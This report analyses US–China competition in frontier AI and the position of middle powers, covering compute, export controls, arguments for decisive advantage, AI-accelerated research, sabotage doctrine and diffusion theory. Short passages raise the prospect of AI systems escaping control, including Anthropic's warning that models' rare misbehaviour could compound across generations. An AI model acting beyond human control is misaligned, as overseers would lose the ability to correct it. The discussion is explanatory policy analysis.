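# Great-power competition in frontier AI and the position of middle powers

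## Frontier AI, the leading states and the middle powers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Officials, executives and journalists often describe the two countries as in a race. Most other states, including some that are rich and technically advanced, rely on American or Chinese models. Writers on AI policy call the more influential of these states middle powers.

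### What goes into a frontier model

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, fixing software or planning an experiment, whereas older AI systems each did one job. The best-known kind, the large language model, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers start with random weights, run huge quantities of text through the model, have it predict each next fragment, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer and work that passes a check, such as code that runs.

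What counts as "frontier" AI changes as the technology advances, which makes the term awkward to define in law. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI processor in 2023, would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about 116 days.

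Developers spend heavily on this processing power, usually called compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings.

Money alone doesn't secure the chips, because very few factories can make them. Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, who led a US commission on AI and national security, warned in their 2021 *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep them running. South Korean firms lead in HBM.

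Data and talent are harder to count. Developers train on text, code and images, much of it from the internet, but they can't scrape some useful data, such as the operating records of Japanese factories. Schmidt and Work called talent the "holy grail" of the competition. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a study by the London international affairs institute Chatham House, includes the example of Britain, which lost talent easily. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, and a steady stream of British researchers has since moved to the United States or out of the universities.

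The electrical power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, and Chatham House thinks it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the United States.

Policy writers use the term "AI stack" for the whole chain from minerals and energy through chips, data centres and models to applications. No country owns the whole stack. American firms depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines (which print circuits on silicon), optics, wafers and memory, as Brookings points out, and those countries depend in turn on American processors, models and cloud services.

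### Who builds the leading models

Three American companies lead the field in December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 next. The order depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build models in the United States.

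China's list is much longer. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi, a maker of phones and household goods, all maintain model families. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that this spread is a strength, because one or two failures would not remove China from the field. The spread does make China more resilient, but it has not given China the best developer. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave all five top places to Anthropic and OpenAI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December.

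### Open weights and export controls

Kimi is an open-weight model, a type that matters a good deal outside the two leading countries. The developer of such a model releases the trained weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code, and from models such as Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through the company's own service. Meta, an American firm, started the current line of open-weight models with LLaMA in February 2023. On Lambert's timeline, the key releases from February to August 2026 are all Chinese. Developers can have practical reasons for giving away something so expensive. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and within three days had to stop taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its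 computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains that releasing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own computers. A downloaded model also appeals to a country without a frontier developer because no foreign company can switch it off, though the country still depends on foreign developers for the next version.

Export controls work in the opposite direction, by requiring a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls that matter most for AI. Its October 2022 rules, described in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), require a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or to send equipment to Chinese factories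 that make chips above a set level of sophistication. For memory chips, that level is 18 nanometres or less for DRAM, which computers use as working memory, and 128 layers or more for NAND, which they use for storage. Officials start from a presumption of denial if a Chinese company owns the factory, and decide case by case if a multinational owns it. The rules also cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad, and Americans who help certain Chinese chip plants. In June 2026 Washington applied export controls to models themselves, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of them for a time. The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from training large models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

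### How governments came to speak of a race

Four official documents mark the main steps.

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, or cabinet, issued a development plan that called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set out to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). On 1 March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), led by Schmidt and Work, submitted a final report whose opening letter said America "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced the first broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security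 (Ford, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025).

Each government cited the other side's plans when explaining its own. The State Council justified its plan partly by pointing to strategies that "the world's major developed countries" were already adopting. Schmidt and Work then cited China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, and in 2022 a senior Commerce official, Thea Rozman Kendler, mentioned China's 2030 goal when she defended the chip controls. This does not prove that the two governments want the same thing. The Chinese plan has long passages on pensions, medical care and industrial upgrading, and it acknowledges that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory and high-end chips.

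American descriptions of the AI contest also changed between 2021 and 2025. NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) said that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". Four years later, the White House made that comparison. Its text, published in an annotated edition by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), says that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The change matters because a race to the moon has a clear end point.

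Vivek Chilukuri, one of the annotators, saw a different difficulty in the administration wanting both "dominance" and allies that would build on American technology. Foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud companies, and he thought partnerships that protected their sovereignty would work better than expecting them simply to depend on Washington.

### The middle powers

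Most of those foreign capitals belong to middle powers. A workable definition of a middle power is a state with real economic or technical weight that does not produce leading frontier models, which rules out the United States and China. People mainly use the term for South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, India and the Gulf states, chiefly Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

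The middle powers have different strengths. South Korea makes memory chips, and Japan makes robots and precision machinery. Germany and France have large industrial customers, and France also has Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer. Britain has strong universities. Canada has cheap, clean power and a cold climate that helps to cool data centres. The Gulf states have fossil fuels and capital, and India has a very large home market. Some also build respectable models. South Korea's science ministry counted eight "notable" Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI.

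Specialists in international relations have disagreed for years about whether a middle power is defined by its military and economic size, its regional influence, its behaviour in international bodies or simply its diplomats' use of the term, and Schwab and colleagues report that the question remains unsettled. Writers on AI use narrower definitions but also disagree. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, uses the term for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out states such as Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which are drafting some of the more ambitious rules. They define middle powers by position, as states that host no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives them some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Chatham House emphasises intention, and counts countries that cannot compete with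 the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops.

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle gives the widest definition of middle powers. According to Al Majalla's magazine article *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (July 2026), she includes every OECD and middle-income country except the two leaders. Taken literally, her definition excludes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which are high-income countries outside the OECD, though the same article treats Gulf states as middle powers.

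Schwab and colleagues also use California's threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which countries host a frontier developer. They rely on other organisations' published estimates of training compute, which put both Mistral and Canada's Cohere below the threshold in July 2026. If Mistral trained one model above it, France would leave the group of middle powers, however far that model trailed Claude or GPT. For questions about power between states, it makes more sense to ask whether a country produces models at the leading edge.

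Many of these governments now say they want "sovereign AI", which Chatham House defines as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. One minister may use the term for a national model that domestic engineers trained from scratch, and another for a domestic data centre full of American chips. No country, including the two leaders, can be completely self-sufficient in AI.

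### Three views of the contest

How much this matters depends on what kind of contest the United States and China are in, and researchers disagree about that.

Some expect a lasting winner because the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, could use it to speed up its own research, industry and weapons until nobody could catch up. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. If this view is right, a margin of a few months could decide which state wins, and a middle power would have to secure good terms from the likely winner before then.

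Others expect a long competition with no clear end. They think diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy or an army, matters most, because a country with the best model gains little from it if its hospitals, factories and officers don't change how they work. Even the American plan, which emphasizes victory, identifies "limited and slow adoption" as the bottleneck. In such a contest, a middle power with good factories and competent ministries has a fair amount to gain and time to gain it.

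Another group thinks "race" is mostly a description, and a poor one. In their view, the word lumps together companies seeking customers and governments with differing aims, and officials who believe in a race may start one by acting as if it were already under way. Coyle objects more mildly. She accepts that the United States and China may be competing on AI, but denies that one side's gain has to be the other's loss, and argues that middle powers can make their own strategic choices without joining either camp.

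## The argument that the first state to reach advanced AI gains lasting dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. He thought the answer depended on how fast AI improved. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the first project to make that transition would probably finish before any other began. If the transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. He thought a transition lasting months or years could go either way. Bostrom worried most about losing control of the AI, and he didn't urge any government to race to build it.

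Later writers applied the idea to the United States and China. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the result the "dominance doctrine". The full argument needs five claims:

1. AI systems come to do much of the work of improving AI.
2. A small lead therefore grows.
3. The leader can turn its lead into military, cyber or economic power before rivals catch up.
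4. The leader can control what it has built.
5. A rival's victory would be worse.

The claims about speed and power imply only that someone will dominate. A government has a reason to race only if it also believes that it could control the technology and that losing would be worse than the dangers of racing.

### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a strong version of this argument in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, to work like billions of tireless scientists and engineers. He thinks a lead of one to three years would leave rival armies unable to compete, and that if AI improves itself fast enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He wants an alliance of democracies to get well ahead and then set safety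 rules for everyone else.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more hedged argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got the chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, and he thought China might then pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. He saw "at least the possibility" that this temporary lead would become durable, because AI can help to build better AI.

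Amodei used stronger language in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million inhabitants, 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He suggests that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Middle powers would gain access to chips by joining, and the coalition would make staying outside steadily less attractive.

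Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more modest claim about permanence. It proposes locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but denies that the contest has a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the chip controls Amodei recommends. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to examine the evidence closely, since much of it also comes from Anthropic.

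### Does AI speed up AI research?

AI already contributes to AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the figure, so the steep rise is more informative than the exact share.

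Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test the company runs whenever it releases a model. The company gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

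Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

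Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models for a better step. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. In a separate set where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

None of these results measures how much faster the whole process moves, because the parts that nobody has sped up limit the overall gain, a constraint engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does half of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the total takes 55% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would cap the speed-up at 10 times. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

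Estimates of how much AI speeds up research differ. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing organisation METR, started from Anthropic's report that its engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as before 2025. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. The two figures may be compatible, because progress doesn't speed up as much as researchers' output does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times faster for AI progress to double in speed.

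Staff surveys are inconclusive. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and found it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate a great deal before AI automates all of it. The evidence therefore supports a real and growing speed-up, but it doesn't yet show self-reinforcing progress without people.

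### When a small lead grows

When AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger lead in capability. One measure of capability is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every *d* months, a leader who is eight months ahead has models that can handle tasks 2^(8/*d*) times as long as those the follower's models can handle.

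| Doubling time | Leader's advantage from an 8-month lead | Follower's limit when the leader's models manage 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 times | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 4 times | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 6.3 times | about 6 hours |
| 2 months | 16 times | 2.5 hours |

The present rate is somewhere in the middle rows. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in June 2026, down from seven. Its own examples, from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later, imply a 180-fold rise, or a doubling about every 3.2 months. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the Mythos model, gives three months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its broad capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

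Estimates for the latest models are imprecise because the models are nearing the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Raschka measured a 93-day gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models. If time horizons double every three to four months, that gap corresponds to a factor of between 1.7 and 2.

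The table shows that a given lag means a larger capability gap as progress speeds up, but it doesn't show the lag getting longer. If both sides keep doubling every four months, a follower that is eight months behind stays eight months behind, and the gap stays at a factor of 4. A lead compounds only if the leader speeds up and the follower doesn't. Suppose the leader starts doubling every two months while the follower still needs four. After a year, the leader has doubled six times and the follower three, so the gap has grown from a factor of 4 to 32. The follower would then need 20 months to reach the level the leader had already reached.

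The argument depends on what stops the follower from speeding up as well. Anthropic's answer is compute, because more chips allow more experiments, the experiments turn up better algorithms, and the resulting models help to build their successors. But followers can also use the leader's public models for their own research, train on those models' outputs (a practice called distillation), or steal the weights. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that poor security at American laboratories made theft almost trivial, and that China could use a stolen copy of an automated researcher to start its own rapid improvement. He added that China might even finish first by taking fewer precautions.

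Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of doing business in China, doubts that anyone can hold such a lead. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he argues that software and know-how are almost impossible to secure, and that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed even as Washington tightened chip controls. How far it has narrowed is disputed, but he makes a good general point that a lead in something so easy to copy needs constant protection.

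Physical limits may also slow growth. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect national AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, growing fast at first and then flattening as electricity, water, chips or skilled workers run short. Their model is qualitative, and the shape of the curve is not based on data. Anthropic accepts that growth could flatten but considers it unlikely, since it has not yet seen this in any of its own measures. If growth does flatten, the leader will probably slow down first, giving the follower time to narrow the gap.

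### From better models to power over rivals

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead confers power is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he credits with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would make a lead of a few years as great an advantage as the coalition had.

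By that estimate, military technology would advance at ten times its old pace or a little more. A lead of two or three years would then match the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War, as he says, but a lead of eight months would be worth only about seven years of ordinary progress, which is useful but well short of what the coalition had. His claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive also requires AI to jump from roughly human to vastly superhuman within those months. Whether that would happen is Bostrom's question about speed, which cannot be answered from current measurements.

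Economic dominance would take longer still. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible once robots do the labour. An economy growing at 30% a year would be nearly 14 times larger after a decade, but rivals would have that decade to buy, copy or steal the robots.

The claim is stronger for cyber power, where models can act directly without anyone first building a factory. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. No defenders were active, and the models had more starting access than the testers intended. Even so, a state with sole access to such a system could do serious damage.

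The first state to develop a powerful AI capability would find it hard to keep it to itself. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview drew attention for its hacking ability in spring 2026, Graylin pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well and was open to any customer. First access also helps defenders. In its first weeks, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and progress was then limited by how fast people could repair them. A state with a brief cyber lead can use it to break into a rival's systems or to strengthen its own, but neither amounts to dominating the rival.

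Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of this argument. Aschenbrenner believes a superintelligent state could find the quietest submarines, send tiny drones to disable missile forces, and shoot down whatever remained. It would have to do all of this at once, without ever rehearsing against its opponent, and a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Better technology alone wouldn't give an attacker enough confidence to take that risk. Graylin expects any strike on China's infrastructure, even a successful one, to bring swift and devastating retaliation. He also notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. A lead that long would be enormous in AI, amounting to a factor of about 4,000 at one doubling every four months, but the United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet nuclear programme.

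Armies are also slow to adopt new tools. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks, but Graylin reports that American security accreditation can take more than a year.

### Control, and the alternative to winning

Building superintelligence first would give a state lasting dominance only if the state could control it. Amadori and colleagues identify whether developers will keep control of AI as the point of disagreement between those who expect dominance and those who expect human extinction. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become.

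The claim about control is hard to reconcile with the claims about speed. When AI does most of the research, each model helps to shape the next, and Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to another until people lose control. Aschenbrenner proposes using part of the lead for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of the rapid improvement. That would reduce an eight-month lead to two months, which the leader could safely accept only if a few months mattered less than the argument assumes. Aschenbrenner recognises this difficulty, which is why he wants a lead of two years and dreads one of two months.

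The remaining claim is that a rival's victory would be worse. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and Aschenbrenner fears that robot forces and constant AI surveillance would remove that check permanently. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and bases his case on democracy's capacity to correct its mistakes. The argument is serious, and China's surveillance in Xinjiang gives it weight.

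The argument that an American victory would be better than a Chinese one assumes that a democracy would stay democratic after gaining power over everybody else. Amodei doesn't take that for granted. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons at home. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that neither country gains the power to dominate. Someone who favors an American victory over a Chinese one may still prefer that outcome, and it is the obvious preference for most of the world's governments.

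### Sabotage

If a decisive lead is possible, a rival that sees one coming has a strong reason to act first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centers on this objection and warns against a bid for monopoly, although Schmidt had led the commission that told the United States in 2021 that it must win the AI competition. The three still accept that a monopoly would bring great power, and they compare its holder to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote.

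For that reason, they argue, any great power would act to stop a rival that was ahead. It would spy on the leading project, then corrupt its training runs or cut its power by cyberattack, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe something like it already exists because AI projects are easy to disrupt. Clancy and Naugle describe the same vulnerability in their model, in which an adversary can go after a country's processors, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. They point to Iran, which has already targeted data centres with drones.

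A rival that wants to stop the leading state by force has to know when to strike, and AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test to signal that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic, discussing how states might verify a pause, observes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Models also improve gradually, which makes the timing harder to judge. A government therefore risks starting a war over a system that threatened nobody, or waiting until it can't get through the other side's defences.

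It's also unclear how much an attack would achieve. Bombs can destroy a data center, but copies of the model weights and the engineers' knowledge may survive. The leader could rebuild underground or spread the work over many sites. But the attacker may not need to end the project, since an eight-month delay would be enough for a country eight months behind to catch up.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, a threat that a state may never have to carry out. A state sabotaging a rival's AI program would have to strike first, in peacetime and perhaps repeatedly, at a country with its own nuclear weapons, so the leading state may doubt that any rival would do it.

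Aschenbrenner proposes that once an American victory is certain, Washington should promise China non-interference and a share of the benefits, partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. To accept, Beijing would have to trust a government that would soon be strong enough to break its promise. If Beijing chose sabotage instead, it could strike outside the United States, because much of the supply chain for American AI runs through Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

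## The argument for a long competition in economic and military use

Some analysts accept that the United States and China are competing over AI, but don't expect either to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They foresee decades of competition in which the countries that use AI most widely and productively pull ahead. Eric Schmidt, who told Washington in 2021 that it had to win the AI competition, has moved some way towards this view. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he and Selina Xu argue that AGI distracts American firms while China concentrates on near-term applications. The journalist Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, compares AI with electricity, which had no single owner and benefited the countries that applied it well.

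### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed the theory behind this view in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries, and need many further inventions and changes in how people work before their benefits appear.

Ding argues that the large gains from a new technology come when farms, factories, railways and offices all use it, and that this depends on a country's supply of ordinary engineers and technicians more than on its best inventors. An older account holds that great powers rise by inventing the important new products first, dominating the few fast-growing industries that make them, and collecting the profits before others can imitate them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*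 quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's version, in which a great power gains its position through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Ding replies that these industries are too small a part of the economy to explain a change in world power.

Electricity shows why putting a new technology to use takes so long. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The bigger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work. In the United States, manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened.

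That was too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy before 1914. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through American industries from sewing machines to bicycles. He also credits the mechanical engineers who knew how to use them. Germany was ahead in synthetic dyes, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States made the larger gains.

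Ding's case study of computers is closer to the present contest. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips and dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. Ding argues that this didn't happen because businesses across the American economy adopted computers faster, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers and computer scientists than Japan's did.

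Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and each has rival explanations. Japan's property and banking crash after 1990, for example, would have held back its economy regardless of how its offices used computers. But the cases show that a country can lead in a celebrated new industry and still fall behind.

On this view, countries compete for three prizes: higher productivity, stronger armed forces, and foreign customers who build on their chips, clouds and models.

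### Productivity and the adoption figures

Nobody can yet measure with much confidence how much AI has added to either country's productivity, so analysts look at how many people and firms use it. In *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used an AI product that generates text, images or code. The company starts from anonymised data on its own customers and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. The United States ranked 21st in the first quarter of 2026, at 31.3%, behind Singapore at 63.4% and France at 47.8%. According to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, the United States rose to 33.0% in the second quarter but stayed 21st, while South Korea rose from 37.1% to 40.6%.

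Comparisons with China are much less certain. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* reports that the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted more than 700 million generative AI users in the first half of 2026, over half the population. Microsoft's estimate from November 2025 implies only about 150 million. CSIS presents that estimate alongside two surveys of organisations, one by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes Research and one by the consultancy McKinsey.

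| Measure | United States | China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, July 2024 (SAS) | 65% | 83% | CSIS |
| Organisations using AI, March 2025 (McKinsey) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | CSIS |
| Working-age people using AI, November 2025 (Microsoft) | 26.3% | 15.4% | CSIS |
| Working-age people using generative AI, second quarter of 2026 (Microsoft) | 33.0% | – | 凤凰网 |
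| People using generative AI, first half of 2026 (official Chinese count) | – | over 50% | Yicai Global |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | CSIS |

Half a year of growth can't explain the gap between 150 million and 700 million. Part of it probably comes from Microsoft's method, since Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of limited coverage in parts of China. The official count would put China ahead of the United States in the share of people who use AI, but Microsoft's estimate would put the United States well ahead, so the evidence doesn't settle which country leads.

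The robot figures are less decisive than they look. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its fivefold lead amounts to roughly a quarter more robots per inhabitant. Many factory robots also repeat a fixed sequence of movements and use little or no AI. Still, the lead gives Chinese firms machines and engineers to build on. RAND, an American research organisation, studied 1,181 AI developers and found Chinese developers more concentrated in robotics, vehicles, manufacturing and energy, and American ones in software, health care, science and cybersecurity (reprinted in part in Zhou, 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). These findings show what firms are trying to sell, but are weak evidence of how many factories have bought it.

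The American figures also show that use by individuals can far exceed adoption by businesses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Some of this gap arises because a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. Even so, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. In China, the most common use of generative AI is asking a chatbot for answers. Much of this use adds AI to existing ways of working, as early factories did when they bought an electric motor but kept the old belts.

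People who share Ding's theory disagree about who is ahead. Krikke thinks China is, because its government pushes AI into factories, logistics and city services, mainly through a policy called AI Plus. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better at spreading important technologies. CSIS notes that Chinese firms have been slow to move to the cloud, which supports Ding's view because firms that already keep their data and software there can add AI more easily.

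### Military use

Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the theory to war in *Engines of Power* (2021), using electricity as their main case. They found that its military effects were broad and depended on civilian industry. Electricity changed communications, ships and arms production over decades, and no single electric weapon decided the balance of power. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, which would favour armed forces with close ties to a strong civilian AI industry. Those ties can be weak even in a leading country. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), an earlier paper, they cited a warning that American military AI projects were cut off from the best civilian practice.

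The best-documented American case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it. The corps ran repeated live exercises with the software, and engineers changed it in response to soldiers' complaints. A targeting team of about 20 people eventually performed roughly as well as one of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison probably overstates the software's benefit, because the smaller team was working in exercises and the larger one in a real war.

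The military has also used such tools in combat. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image-recognition algorithms had helped find targets for that month's air strikes in Iraq and Syria, which hit more than 85 targets. People checked the algorithms' suggestions. In an earlier exercise, Central Command tried software that recommended weapons and an order of attack, but the software often did worse than human planners.

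These systems were not the frontier models of their day. Maven's value came from years of fitting fairly ordinary image recognition to the way a headquarters works, much as Ding's theory would predict. It is hard to judge whether the Chinese army has done anything similar, because no public figures compare adoption in the two forces.

### Foreign customers

A country also gains when others build on its technology. Sales pay for the next generation of chips and models. A ministry or bank abroad that has trained its staff and arranged its data around one supplier's cloud will find switching expensive, and its engineers will tend to write new software for the same system.

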